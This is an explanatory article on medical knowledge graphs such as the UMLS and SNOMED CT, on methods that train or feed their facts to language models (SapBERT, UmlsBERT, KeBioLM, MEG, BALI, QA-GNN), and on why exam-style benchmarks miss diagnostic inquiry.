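# Medical knowledge graphs in language models and the learning of diagnostic inquiry

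## What are medical knowledge graphs, language models and diagnostic inquiry?

A medical knowledge graph is a database of medical facts in which each entry links two things by a named relation, such as a disease and the organ it affects or a drug and the condition it treats. A language model is a neural network that learns to interpret and produce text by training on very large amounts of it. Since about 2019, researchers have combined the two in many ways, hoping that a model with access to curated facts will make fewer medical mistakes. A doctor making a diagnosis needs such facts, but starts with a complaint and almost none of the patient's story, and has to work out what to ask, which tests to order and when the answer is good enough to act on. This process is called diagnostic inquiry, and a system that answers medical questions well may not be good at it.

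### Concepts, triples and ontologies

Doctors may write "heart attack", "myocardial infarction", "cardiac infarction" or "MI" for the same condition, and a computer that only compares strings of letters will treat these as four different things. Medical vocabularies avoid this problem by giving each meaning, called a concept, its own identifying code and linking it to the various names people use for it, called synonyms. In SNOMED CT, a vocabulary for health records, the code for this concept is 22298006, and Find-A-Code's *Myocardial infarction 22298006 SNOMED CT code* lists "Heart attack" and "Infarction of heart" among the synonyms.

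The same record holds two facts about the concept. Each has the form (head concept, relation, tail concept), and the usual name for an entry of this form is a triple:

- (myocardial infarction, finding site, myocardium structure)
- (myocardial infarction, associated morphology, infarct)

The myocardium is the heart muscle, and an infarct is tissue that has died for lack of blood. So the two triples together define a heart attack as the death of heart muscle from a failed blood supply.

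A further relation, "is a", links each concept to a more general one. Acute myocardial infarction is a myocardial infarction, which belongs to broader classes of heart disease. A program can search for a broad class and use these links to find every patient with one of the narrower diseases, without a list of the diseases' names. A concept can have several parents, according to SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT Starter Guide*, so the hierarchy is not a strict tree.

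An ontology is a curated vocabulary of this kind, with concepts and defined relations between them. Its curators decide in advance which relations may join which types of concept. In SNOMED CT, for example, a finding site must be a body structure, so an editor cannot enter a bacterium. A knowledge graph can be any set of triples, regardless of who collected them or how strictly. Anyone can turn an ontology into a knowledge graph by writing out its relations as triples, but many graphs come from software that extracts facts from articles, and these graphs often lack an ontology's rules.

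The two triples above record what a heart attack is, but not its symptoms, which a doctor needs to know to diagnose one. Recording those takes a triple such as (myocardial infarction, has symptom, chest pain). Facts of this kind mostly come from other resources, and whether a graph contains them matters a good deal for diagnosis.

### The UMLS

Researchers who want to give a language model medical facts usually start from the Unified Medical Language System, or UMLS, which the US National Library of Medicine (NLM) first released in 1990. It has three parts: the Metathesaurus, the Semantic Network and the SPECIALIST Lexicon.

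The Metathesaurus is by far the most used. It brings other organisations' vocabularies together in one database and links the entries that mean the same thing. NLM's *UMLS 2025AB Release Available* (2025) gives its size as about 3.49 million concepts and 17.39 million names, from 190 source vocabularies. That is roughly five names for every concept. (The release of May 2026 is slightly larger, with 195 vocabularies.)

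SNOMED CT lists high blood pressure as "Hypertension" and "High blood pressure", while the US National Cancer Institute's thesaurus has "Vascular Hypertensive Disorder". *FEDRR*, a paper on checking large ontologies for errors, shows how NLM links these names under one concept unique identifier (CUI), C0020538. A single word can also have several meanings. *Exploiting MeSH indexing in MEDLINE to generate a data set* counts five UMLS concepts for the word "cold", including low temperature, the common cold and chronic obstructive lung disease. Entity linking is the task of matching a stretch of text to the concept it names, and nearly every system that combines a graph with a language model depends on it. If the linker matches "cold" to low temperature when the writer meant the common cold, the model receives accurate facts about the wrong concept.

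The Metathesaurus also keeps the relations between concepts. Zeng, Frisoni and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Done with UMLS Injection into Language Models*, counted 1,037 distinct relation names in the 2025AB release. NLM sorts these relations into 13 broad categories, but it does not try to reconcile the vocabularies. According to an archived NLM *Fact Sheet*, the Metathesaurus preserves the many views of its sources and is not a single ontology of NLM's own. If two vocabularies arrange the same disease differently, the Metathesaurus keeps both arrangements.

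The Semantic Network groups the concepts in the Metathesaurus into about 130 semantic types, such as "Disease or Syndrome" and "Pharmacologic Substance", and defines 54 relations that may hold between these types. Every concept has at least one type, so a program can check, for example, that a word it has linked to a concept names a disease and not a drug.

The SPECIALIST Lexicon is a dictionary of more than a million medical and general English words and terms, with their spellings and inflected forms. It lets software recognise that "treats", "treated" and "treating" are forms of one verb, and several entity linkers rely on it.

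Most researchers cut the UMLS down to a much smaller graph before giving any of it to a model, so two studies described as using "UMLS" may have used quite different facts.

### SNOMED CT, ICD, the HPO and PrimeKG

Four other resources come up constantly in this literature, and people built them for different jobs.

Clinicians use SNOMED CT to record what they find and do, in enough detail that software can later search the records by meaning. It is one of the UMLS's source vocabularies, and its publisher, SNOMED International, issues a new international edition every month.

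The International Classification of Diseases (ICD) is used to count deaths and illnesses, and the World Health Organization (WHO) describes its eleventh revision as the international standard for recording and comparing such data. A classification like this needs a manageable set of categories more than fine detail, so SNOMED International publishes maps from its own concepts to ICD codes.

The Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) covers the observable abnormalities of disease, such as signs, symptoms and abnormal test results. *The Human Phenotype Ontology in 2024* (Gargano, Matentzoglu and colleagues, 2023) describes its wide use in diagnosis, especially of genetic disease. The HPO team also publishes links from diseases to the abnormalities they produce. The April 2023 version had over 13,000 terms and over 156,000 such links, according to *A phenotype-based AI pipeline outperforms human experts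 in differentially diagnosing rare diseases*. These links are much closer to what a diagnostician needs than the definitions in SNOMED CT.

PrimeKG is a knowledge graph for research in precision medicine, which tries to fit treatment to each patient's biology. It combines 20 existing resources. *Building a knowledge graph to enable precision medicine* (2023) reports that it contains 17,080 diseases and 4,050,249 relationships among entities ranging from genes and proteins to symptoms and drugs.

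A newer graph, OptimusKG, offers some evidence of how far the triples in a graph of this size can be trusted. Vittor, Noori and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Unifying biomedical knowledge in a modern multimodal graph*. It has about 191,000 concepts and 21.8 million relationships, and they had an AI agent search the scientific literature for evidence on a sample of these. The agent found support for 70.0% of the sampled relationships. It found no support for 83.4% of a set of deliberately false ones, so about one false relationship in six did get some support. The unsupported real relationships came mostly from laboratory and genomic databases. Vittor and colleagues suggest that these may be facts not yet covered in the literature. That seems plausible, but some could equally be errors, and this kind of check cannot separate the two.

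### How a language model comes to hold medical facts

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers in its network, often many billions, that determine the probability it assigns to each possible next token given the text so far.

Pretraining sets most of these numbers. The training program runs through an enormous body of text and at each position compares the model's prediction with the token that really comes next. The penalty at that position is

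$$-\log p(\text{actual next token} \mid \text{text so far})$$

which is close to zero when the model gave the right token a high probability and large when it did not. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty. After enough sentences about blocked coronary arteries, the model puts most of its probability on "infarction" after the word "myocardial". Nobody entered that as a fact. It is a by-product of getting better at prediction. (BERT, a model from 2018 that dominated the early medical work, learned by filling in hidden words instead of predicting the next one, but the principle is the same.)

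Developers then do supervised fine-tuning. They collect a much smaller set of prompts with good responses, such as patients' questions with doctors' answers, and train the model on them with the same penalty. The model learns what sort of response people want, along with some more facts.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts instead of copying a given response. A person or a program scores each attempt, and training makes the choices behind high-scoring attempts more likely. The score, or reward, might be 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one. This matters for inquiry because the reward can depend on the result of a whole conversation, including the questions the model asked.

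A model trained this way can usually identify where a heart attack does its damage, but no row in the network holds the triple (myocardial infarction, finding site, myocardium structure). Chang and Sung (2024), in *Use of SNOMED CT in Large Language Models*, note that models embed facts implicitly across their parameters, which makes the facts hard to verify or change. A developer can question the model, but a different wording may produce a different answer. Zeng and colleagues add that such knowledge is costly to update and depends on what the pretraining text contained, so a model may learn little about a disease that few authors write about.

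People can correct a graph by editing an entry. For the 2025AB release, NLM updated 32 English vocabularies and 43 translated ones, including SNOMED CT and the drug vocabulary RxNorm. A language model whose training ended earlier does not reflect these changes until somebody retrains it or supplies the new version.

Knowledge integration is any method that gives a model structured facts. The usual argument for using a graph is that its facts are easier to inspect, correct and update than those stored in a model's weights. Some researchers train the graph's facts into the weights. Others attach a separate module that processes the graph, or place the facts in the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program fetches outside material for the prompt when a question is asked. GraphRAG fetches a subgraph, the small part of a graph that bears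 on one question or patient. The ease of updating a graph favours methods that leave the facts outside the model. Training them into the weights may well improve a model's medical performance, but it makes them harder to inspect and correct.

### One consultation

A man of 58 comes to an emergency department and says his chest has hurt since breakfast. The doctor's differential diagnosis, the ranked list of diseases that could still explain his findings, includes a heart attack, a clot in the lungs, a tear in the wall of the aorta, pneumonia, acid reflux and a strained muscle. She asks what the pain is like and whether it spreads. He says it is a heavy pressure that runs down his left arm. She moves the heart attack up her list and the strained muscle down.

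Next she asks whether the pain started suddenly and tore through to his back. She doesn't expect him to say yes, because a torn aorta is much rarer than a heart attack. But the blood-thinning drugs that help in a heart attack can kill a patient whose aorta has torn, so she wants to check for a tear early. He says no, and his blood pressure is the same in both arms.

She orders an electrocardiogram, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, because it is quick and cheap. It looks normal, which makes a heart attack less likely but doesn't rule it out, since some heart attacks leave the first tracing unchanged. So she orders a blood test for troponin, a protein that leaks out of damaged heart muscle. The first result is borderline. Because troponin takes hours to rise, she repeats the test instead of sending him home. The second result is several times higher. She calls the cardiologist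 and orders no more tests, since none is likely to change what she does next.

Diagnostic inquiry is the process of choosing the next question or test, updating the differential with the result, and deciding when to stop. She was doing this between the complaint and the phone call. A policy is the rule a person or program uses to make those choices from what is known so far. One natural rule is to pick the question or test with the highest information gain, meaning the largest expected fall in uncertainty about the diagnosis. Her question about the aorta might not have had the highest information gain, but she asked it because of the harm a missed diagnosis could cause.

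### The same case as an exam question

A licensing examination would present the man's case in a paragraph giving his age, the heavy pain, the symptoms in his left arm, the equal blood pressures, the normal tracing and the two troponin results, and then ask for the most likely diagnosis from a list of four. A candidate still needs medical knowledge to answer, and sometimes several steps of reasoning. But the examiner has already chosen and obtained the findings that matter and left out nearly everything irrelevant. The borderline result that might have sent him home is harmless here because the candidate sees the second result at the same time.

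Researchers call a test that gives the model the whole case at once a static evaluation. MedQA, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions from medical examinations, is static, and its questions average about 117 words. Zeng and colleagues reviewed 25 studies of UMLS and question answering, 15 of which used closed-form tests like MedQA. They caution that benchmarks for medical question answering do not capture how real clinical decisions are made over time and under uncertainty.

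In an interactive evaluation, the model starts with part of the case and must ask for the rest. Typically a second program plays the patient, using the complete record and revealing a finding only when the model asks about it. Evaluators can then score the final diagnosis and, separately, information coverage, the share of relevant findings that the model obtained by asking. The two scores can differ, since a model may guess the diagnosis correctly after a single question. A model may also collect every finding by asking about everything, which in a hospital would take time and money and expose the patient to needless tests.

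Medical facts could plausibly help a model learn diagnostic inquiry. A model that knows which diseases cause chest pain, and what else each of them causes, has in principle much of what it needs to work out which finding would distinguish them. But the triple (myocardial infarction, has symptom, chest pain) contains no frequency, no price for the next test and no information about what to ask first, and much medical writing reports the findings of an inquiry without the choices that led to them. It is therefore an open question whether a model given the facts also learns how to inquire, and examination scores cannot settle it.

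## How is structured knowledge trained into a model?

Training changes a model's weights only in response to a penalty, so researchers must first turn a graph into exercises that the model can get wrong. An exercise might be a pair of names that mean the same thing, a sentence made from a triple, or a list of numbers that summarises a concept's place in the graph. The model cannot learn what the exercises leave out, such as the type of a relation or the vocabulary it came from.

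Most of the early work used BERT-type models, and many of the researchers started from PubMedBERT, which was trained on text from PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers. A BERT model of the usual size has about 110 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It produces a vector of 768 numbers for each token in a text rather than writing answers, and a small extra layer turns the vectors into a decision, such as whether a word belongs to a disease name. Cosine similarity measures how alike two vectors are. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

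### Synonyms: SapBERT

The drug hydroxychloroquine is also called HCQ and sold under the brand name Plaquenil. A model trained only to fill in hidden words may give these three names quite different vectors. In *Self-Alignment Pretraining for Biomedical Entity Representations*, Liu, Shareghi and colleagues (2020) used synonyms from the UMLS to train a model, SapBERT, to give such names similar vectors.

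They took about 9.7 million English names from the UMLS, each with its concept code, and made 11.8 million pairs of names that share a code. No concept supplied more than 50 pairs. The training program works through 256 pairs at a time. Within each batch it forms triplets of an anchor name $a$, a synonym $p$ and a name $n$ of some other concept, and keeps only the triplets in which

$$\lVert f(a)-f(p)\rVert \ \ge\ \lVert f(a)-f(n)\rVert+\lambda$$

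where $f$ gives the model's vector for a name and $\lambda$ is a margin of 0.2. In these triplets the wrong name lies closer to the anchor than the right one does. Most triplets are easy and would teach the model nothing. When Liu and colleagues switched the selection off, accuracy on one test of medical phrases from Reddit fell from 67.2% to 52.3%.

The surviving pairs go into this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{|X_b|}\sum_{i}\left[\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\Big(1+\sum_{n\in N_i}e^{\alpha(S_{in}-\epsilon)}\Big)+\frac{1}{\beta}\log\Big(1+\sum_{p\in P_i}e^{-\beta(S_{ip}-\epsilon)}\Big)\right]$$

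Here $X_b$ is the set of names in the batch, $S_{in}$ is the cosine similarity between anchor $i$ and a name from another concept, and $S_{ip}$ is its similarity to a synonym. $N_i$ and $P_i$ are the sets of non-synonyms and synonyms selected for the anchor. The constants are $\alpha=2$, $\beta=50$ and $\epsilon=0.5$. The first term grows when the anchor is too similar to a non-synonym, and the second grows when it is not similar enough to a synonym.

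Suppose the anchor is "hydroxychloroquine" and the model gives it an invented similarity of 0.8 to "chloroquine", a different drug with a similar name, but only 0.3 (also invented) to "Plaquenil". The first term is then $\tfrac12\log(1+e^{0.6})\approx0.52$ and the second is $\tfrac1{50}\log(1+e^{10})\approx0.20$, for a total of 0.72. If training swapped the two similarities, the total would be about 0.26, and the selection rule would already have dropped the triplet.

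Software links a new phrase to a concept by finding the UMLS name with the nearest vector. SapBERT training raised PubMedBERT's accuracy at linking disease names in abstracts from 77.8% to 92.0%, and its accuracy on patients' posts about side effects from 42.5% to 70.5%. The gain was smaller on MedMentions, a test with about 3.4 million candidate concepts, where accuracy rose from 43.9% to 50.8%.

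SapBERT learns from the graph only which names refer to the same concept. The loss treats a disease's parent class as a non-match, just like an unrelated drug. The rule that selects non-matches for training probably picks closely related concepts more often, since their names tend to look alike. Liu and colleagues planned to add broader and narrower concepts later. SapBERT also encodes each name without its surrounding sentence, so "cold" gets one vector for all its meanings.

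Researchers still build on the method. *Biomedical Entity Linking for Dutch* (2024), for example, describes a Dutch version fine-tuned on text gathered automatically from Wikipedia.

### Facts as words to predict

Other researchers kept BERT's own exercise, filling in hidden words, and used the graph to change either the accepted answers or the text.

In *UmlsBERT*, Michalopoulos, Wang and colleagues (2020) changed which words count as correct when the model predicts a hidden word. If the hidden word is "lungs", ordinary training accepts only "lungs" and treats "pulmonary" as wrong as any other word. *UmlsBERT* accepts every word in the model's vocabulary that shares the hidden word's UMLS code, so "lung", "lungs" and "pulmonary" all count. They also gave each of 44 semantic types its own vector and added it to the input vector of every word of that type. They trained the model on about two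 million notes and reports from MIMIC-III, a database of US intensive-care records.

UmlsBERT did best on four of five clinical language tasks. On MedNLI, which tests whether one clinical sentence follows from another, it scored 83.0%, against 81.2% for Bio_ClinicalBERT, the model it started from. Unlike the other models, it also gave similar vectors to "kidney" and "ren", and to "feet" and "pedal". But UmlsBERT had a million more training steps on hospital notes than Bio_ClinicalBERT, and Michalopoulos and colleagues don't report results for a model that had those steps without the UMLS, so some of the gain may come from the extra training on notes.

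UmlsBERT uses synonyms and types but none of the relations between concepts. Mannion, Chevalier and colleagues (2023), in *UMLS-KGI-BERT*, put the relations in by writing each triple as a short sequence: the head's name, a special token for the relation, and the tail's name. They then set three exercises alongside the usual hidden words:

- predict the tail's name when it is hidden
- predict the hidden relations along a path of linked triples
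- decide whether a triple is true or false

Half the triples in the true-or-false exercise are real. The program makes the others by swapping in concepts of the same broad kind or by changing the relation.

Mannion and colleagues tested this on nine tasks of marking terms in French, Spanish and English text, and the extra training improved the existing models on eight. The largest English gain was on a set of molecular biology terms, where PubMedBERT's F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false answers, out of 100) rose from 81.1 to 85.2. On the other two English sets it rose by less than one point. The training data also included clinical case reports, and again no control model was trained on the reports alone, so the study cannot separate the effect of the triples from that of the reports.

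The list of relations matters more for diagnosis. Mannion and colleagues used seven: parent, child, synonym, broader, narrower and two that concern qualifiers. None of these connects a disease to its symptoms or a drug to its use, so a model could master all three exercises without learning the symptoms of pneumonia.

In *Injecting Structured Biomedical Knowledge into Language Models*, Klila, Souihi and colleagues (2026) built a graph of 3.4 million concepts and 34.2 million relations of 1,005 types from the UMLS. They wrote it out as text for continual pretraining, which resumes a finished model's original training on new material. One triple becomes "Autoimmune diseases cause of Autoimmune opsoclonus myoclonus". The text for each concept also gives its synonyms, semantic types and definitions. The stored triple lists the two concepts in the opposite order, so a program that copied that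 order would have stated the causation backwards.

The corpus has about 100 million words, fewer than three words for each relation in the graph. That is too few to state every relation in a sentence like the one above, so much of the graph may not have reached the models. Klila and colleagues report that BERT, which had no medical training, improved most on question answering, while BioBERT, which had already trained on biomedical papers, showed mixed effects. BioBERT's result would be expected if those papers already state many of the facts in the UMLS. Klila and colleagues also compared the method with GraphRAG on the same graph.

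### Adapters

All of these methods change the main model's weights, and training on new material can damage what a model already does well. An adapter avoids this. It is a small module that developers insert between the layers of a finished model, and they train only the module. In the common design it computes

$$h' = h + U\,\sigma(D\,h)$$

where $h$ is a token's vector as it leaves a layer, $D$ shrinks it to a shorter vector, $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function and $U$ expands it again. If $U$ is zero the module does nothing, so the original model is always recoverable by taking the adapters out.

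Liu and colleagues applied SapBERT's training to adapters with about 13% and 1% of the full model's parameters. On disease names in abstracts, full training reached 92.0%, the larger adapter 91.5% and the smaller one 90.9%. The gap was wider on patients' posts, with scores of 70.5%, 67.5% and 65.7%. They conclude that carrying the knowledge over to a different style of language takes more parameters.

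An adapter stores whatever its training exercises contain, and a developer can train a new one for each UMLS release without changing the main model. But the facts in an adapter are as hard to read as those in any other weights. *External Knowledge Integration in Large Language Models* (Yadav, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) lists KG-Adapter and InfuserKI, both from 2024, among later methods for larger models that generate text.

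### Concepts as points in space: TransE and KeBioLM

A graph embedding gives every concept a vector computed from its links. TransE, which Antoine Bordes and colleagues introduced in 2013, also gives one to each relation, and treats the relation as a step from head to tail. Its score for a triple is

$$s(h,r,t) = -\lVert \mathbf{h}+\mathbf{r}-\mathbf{t}\rVert$$

so a triple scores best, at zero, when adding the relation's vector to the head's lands exactly on the tail. Suppose, in two invented dimensions, that omalizumab is at (0.2, 0.9) and "may treat" is the step (0.5, −0.4). The sum is (0.7, 0.5). If asthma is at that point the triple scores 0, and if migraine is at (0.1, 0.3) the false triple scores about −0.63. Training moves the vectors until real triples score higher than made-up ones by a set margin.

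TransE keeps relation types, but it represents one-to-many relations poorly, which matters for diagnosis because a doctor needs to tell a disease's symptoms apart. If pneumonia causes both cough and fever, the vector for pneumonia plus the vector for "has symptom" should equal the vectors for both symptoms. This can hold exactly only if cough and fever have the same vector, so training on a relation with many tails pulls the tails' vectors together.

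Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Biomedical Pretrained Language Models with Knowledge*, built TransE vectors for some 477,000 UMLS concepts into a language model, KeBioLM. Its first eight layers process only the text. The model then marks the stretches that name a concept, compares each with the concept vectors, and adds a weighted average of the 100 nearest to the vectors of the words. Four more layers process the mixture. The loss adds three penalties:

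$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{MLM}+\mathcal{L}_{ED}+\mathcal{L}_{EL}$$

for hidden words, for finding the mentions, and for linking each to the right concept. An entity linker had labelled 3.5 million PubMed documents to supply the answers, so its mistakes went into the training too.

KeBioLM averaged 87.1 on five term-marking tasks, against 86.3 for PubMedBERT, and 81.2 on three tasks of identifying relations in text, against 80.6. When Yuan and colleagues started from random concept vectors instead of TransE's, the term-marking average fell by 0.4 points and the relation average by 1.2. So the graph's relations helped slightly.

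They also tested how many facts KeBioLM could reproduce, using 143,771 fill-in-the-blank questions made from UMLS triples. For "omalizumab may treat", KeBioLM gave asthma, while SciBERT, a model trained on scientific papers, gave migraine. Over all relation types, KeBioLM had a correct answer among its first five only 3.26% of the time, against 2.75% for SciBERT. On questions that did not contain the answer's name, KeBioLM's figure was 1.48%. The test is hard because the model must produce a whole name token by token, but a model that scores this low is clearly not a substitute for the graph.

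### MEG: graph vectors inside a language model

*MEG* (Cabello, Martin-Turrero and colleagues, 2024) brought graph vectors to models that write answers, using Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B as base models. Each base model has its own space of vectors, with 4,096 numbers each, so a graph vector must be translated into that space before the model can use it.

They first computed a vector of 256 numbers for each of about 300,000 UMLS concepts. The program for this, GraphSAGE, starts from SapBERT's vector for the concept's name and mixes in those of its neighbours. A mapping network with 1.2 million parameters, $f$, then turns each result into a vector of the language model's size. Cabello and colleagues trained it together with the language model on nearly 298,000 short exercises, each with a concept's vector placed in the prompt. The loss was

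$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\mathcal{L}_c+\beta\mathcal{L}_{bt}+\mathcal{L}_{ce},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{bt}=\sum_i\big(1-\cos(x_i,\,g(f(x_i)))\big)$$

$\mathcal{L}_{ce}$ is the ordinary next-token penalty. $\mathcal{L}_c$ pulls a mapped vector towards the language model's own vectors for the same concept and away from those for other concepts. $\mathcal{L}_{bt}$ uses a second network, $g$, to map the vector back, and penalizes differences between the result and the original $x_i$, which discourages the mapping from discarding the graph's information.

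After a further round of training on exam questions, an entity linker finds the concepts in a question, the mapping network translates their vectors, and the language model receives the translated vectors alongside the text. Each MedQA question gets 20 vectors, chosen at random if the linker finds more than 20 concepts.

Cabello and colleagues report that MEG scored on average 6.7 points higher than BioMistral and 9.9 points higher than MediTron across four question sets. Both of those models had trained on large amounts of medical text. Much of the gain comes from MEG's newer base models. BioMistral started from an older version of Mistral, and MEG built on that same version beat it by 2.7 points (61.5 against 58.8). MediTron started from Llama 2 and averaged 60.0. Plain Llama 3 averaged 66.3, and MEG built on Llama 3 averaged 69.9, a gain of 3.6 points. Meerkat, a model of similar size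 trained on synthetic step-by-step reasoning, reached 70.3% on MedQA, while the best Mistral version of MEG reached 60.8%.

GraphSAGE ignores relation types, so it treats "may treat" and "may cause" links the same way. Cabello and colleagues tried a variant that uses relation types. It was far better at identifying the links in the graph, but MedQA accuracy stayed between 52.1% and 54.2% whichever graph program they used. They suggest that the vectors help the language model draw on the relevant part of the knowledge it already has. If so, MEG adds less new medical knowledge than its name implies.

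### BALI: matching two views of a concept

MEG needs an entity linker and a store of vectors whenever it answers. To remove both requirements, *BALI* (Sakhovskiy and Tutubalina, 2025) trains a graph encoder, which computes a concept's vector from its neighbours, alongside a BERT-type text encoder, and then discards the graph encoder.

Their data were 1.67 million sentences from PubMed abstracts that mention about 600,000 UMLS concepts. For each mention, the text encoder produces a vector $e_i$ from the sentence, and the graph encoder produces $g_i$ from the concept and up to three of its neighbours. The loss rewards the program for matching each mention with its own concept among the $B$ concepts in the batch:

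$$\mathcal{L}_{align}=-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\frac{\exp(\cos(e_i,g_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}\exp(\cos(e_i,g_j)/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss separates near matches. The usual hidden-word penalty runs at the same time, so that the model keeps its command of language.

Training on sentences with an alignment loss raised PubMedBERT's accuracy from 63.1% to 65.2% on PubMedQA, from 38.1% to 39.8% on MedQA and from 67.8% to 74.0% on BioASQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Sakhovskiy and Tutubalina also ran a control that the earlier studies lack, training the model on the same sentences without the alignment loss. The control reached 63.8% on PubMedQA and 70.6% on BioASQ, so nearly half of the BioASQ gain came from the additional text. The remaining 3.4 points are about as large as the standard deviation between runs on that test, which was 3.4 to 4.1 points.

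Alignment can also undo earlier training. BALI training reduced the share of social media phrases that SapBERT linked correctly from 39.6% to 28.0%. The formula for BALI's graph encoder, like GraphSAGE's, has no term for relation type. A second version of BALI instead writes the neighbouring triples out as text, including the relation names. It did slightly worse than the graph-encoder version with small models, but somewhat better on two of three tests with a larger one. GPT-4 scored 86.1% on MedQA without a graph in the same comparison, which helps to explain why many researchers have moved from small encoders to large language models.

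### Cost, updates and provenance

These methods take little compute compared with pretraining. SapBERT took about five hours on four consumer GPUs, BALI about nine hours on four data-centre GPUs, and MEG's first phase four hours on four GPUs. UmlsBERT had the longest reported time, ten days on two GPUs. Repeating such a run for each UMLS release is feasible, but anyone who has fine-tuned the model for a particular task must then fine-tune it again.

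Removing a fact is harder, because further training on a corrected graph does not guarantee that the old fact is gone. Yadav and colleagues list ROME and MEMIT, both from 2022, among the methods that try to edit facts directly in the weights. MEG partly avoids the problem because it keeps its concept vectors outside the language model. Cabello and colleagues suggest that a new concept's vector could be the average of its neighbours' vectors, but they did not test this.

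Every method here also loses provenance, so a user can't find out from the trained model which vocabulary a fact came from or whether two vocabularies disagreed. The UMLS gives each appearance of a name in a source vocabulary its own identifier, which lets a user trace it to SNOMED CT or to a drug list. SapBERT's preparation merges identical names, and Klila and colleagues joined all the definitions of a concept into one field, including 24 for congenital heart defects. Some newer work uses paths through the graph during training to order the questions or score a model's reasoning, without trying to store the graph in the model.

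## How does a model consult a knowledge graph when it answers?

Researchers can also leave the graph outside the model and look up the part relevant to each question. A program finds the concepts in the question, collects the facts connected to them, discards most of those facts and passes the rest to the model. Zeng and colleagues name the stages entity linking, subgraph retrieval and knowledge injection. A fact lost at one stage usually can't be recovered later, because each stage works only with the output of the previous one.

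Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) follow the question "Which drugs should patients with hyperuricemia use with caution?" through the whole process in *Propagating construction-time knowledge quality into medical question answering*. Hyperuricemia is an excess of uric acid in the blood, which can lead to gout. Their graph holds 34,672 triples that language models extracted from Chinese guidelines on diabetes.

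### Finding the concepts

The linker first searches the question for names that appear in the graph. It finds "patients with hyperuricemia" word for word and gives the match a confidence of 1.0. If that search fails, the linker splits the question into words and compares each with the graph's names. As a last resort, it accepts names with a similar spelling.

Systems built on the UMLS usually rely on ready-made linkers, most commonly scispaCy. MetaMap, another widely used linker, typically finds more concepts in the same text. When Zeng and colleagues checked both by hand on the answer options of ten exam questions, MetaMap missed fewer of the right concepts but returned a larger share of wrong ones.

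A linker may miss a concept, choose the wrong sense of a word like "cold", or return concepts such as "patient" that are correct but useless. If it ignores negation, it links "no fever" to the concept fever. Answer options in multiple-choice questions can be harder to link because they may be only two or three words long, with no surrounding sentence to clarify the meaning. If an option doesn't link to any concept, the graph has no path from the question to that answer.

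### Expanding and pruning

The matched concepts are called seeds. From each seed, the program follows relations to neighbouring concepts, and in Hu and colleagues' system it goes up to two steps. One step from the seed are these two triples:

- (patients with hyperuricemia, use with caution, diuretics)
- (patients with hyperuricemia, not suitable for, niacin-type lipid-lowering drugs)

Diuretics make the kidneys pass more water, and niacin-type drugs lower fats in the blood. A second step would reach other facts about those drugs, such as the conditions they treat.

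Many systems also look for bridge nodes, concepts that lie on a path between two seeds. If a question mentioned hyperuricemia and a swollen big toe, gout would be a bridge. Some systems keep the bridges between any two seeds, which can make the subgraph many times larger than in systems that keep only bridges between a concept in the question and one in an answer option.

Most systems stop at two steps. Zeng and colleagues trace this convention to earlier work on graphs of everyday knowledge, which have far fewer links per concept than the UMLS. Stopping sooner may miss the relevant chain of facts, but going further is hardly possible, since a neighbourhood in the full UMLS can exceed a million concepts within five steps. A vague complaint makes this worse. The 58-year-old man who says only that his chest hurts supplies a single seed concept, which connects to a great many diseases.

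So the program has to prune. Hu and colleagues rank each triple $t$ for a question $q$ by

$$\text{score}(t,q)=\alpha\,Q(t)+(1-\alpha)\,\text{rel}(t,q)$$

where $Q(t)$ is a reliability score from 0 to 1 that the program computed when it built the graph, $\text{rel}$ is the triple's relevance to the question, and $\alpha$ is 0.4. Both triples above have a reliability of 0.90 and a relevance of 1, so each scores $0.4\times0.90+0.6\times1=0.96$. A neighbouring triple with a reliability of 0.60 would score 0.84. The program keeps the best 15.

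The relevance score in this formula is only the linker's confidence in the matched concept, so every triple that contains "patients with hyperuricemia" has the same relevance, whether it concerns drugs, diet or blood tests. Reliability alone decides their order. That may be good enough when a concept has a few dozen facts, but when it has thousands, the fact that answers the question could easily be ranked too low to be included.

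### Reading the subgraph with a neural network

One way to give the model the retained facts is to process them with a graph neural network, which assigns each concept a vector and repeatedly updates it using the vectors of its neighbours. Yasunaga, Ren and colleagues (2021) built *QA-GNN*, a well-known system of this kind for multiple-choice questions.

Suppose the hyperuricemia question came with four options, one of them "diuretics". QA-GNN handles each option separately. It joins the question and the option into one text, matches the concepts in both to the graph, and collects the concepts on paths of up to two steps between those matches. For medical questions, it uses a small graph of 9,958 concepts built from DrugBank, a drug database, and one source vocabulary of the UMLS.

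A language model then estimates how well each concept's name fits the text, and the program keeps the 200 best. Next the program adds one extra node, the context node, which stands for the question and option together. It starts with the language model's vector for that text, and the program connects it to every linked concept. In each round, the network updates the vector $h_t$ of every node $t$:

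$$h_t^{(\ell+1)}=f_n\Big(\sum_{s\in N_t\cup\{t\}}\alpha_{st}\,m_{st}\Big)+h_t^{(\ell)},\qquad m_{st}=f_m\big(h_s^{(\ell)},u_s,r_{st}\big)$$

Here $N_t$ is the set of the node's neighbours, and $m_{st}$ is the message from neighbour $s$. The message depends on the neighbour's vector, its type $u_s$ (whether it came from the question, the option or neither) and its relation $r_{st}$ to the node. The attention weight $\alpha_{st}$ sets how much the message counts, and the network computes it from the same information and the relevance scores. $f_n$ and $f_m$ are small trained functions.

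As an example with invented values, suppose each vector is a single number and $f_n$ leaves its input unchanged. The node for diuretics starts at 0.2. It receives 0.9 from the context node with a weight of 0.5, 0.6 from hyperuricemia with a weight of 0.3, and its own 0.2 with a weight of 0.1. The weighted sum is 0.65, which is added to the starting value to give 0.85.

After the last round, a final layer scores the option using the language model's original vector for the text, the context node's final vector and a summary vector of the whole subgraph. The model answers with the highest-scoring option. Because messages depend on the relation, the network can in principle treat "use with caution" differently from "treats", something the graph program in MEG could not do.

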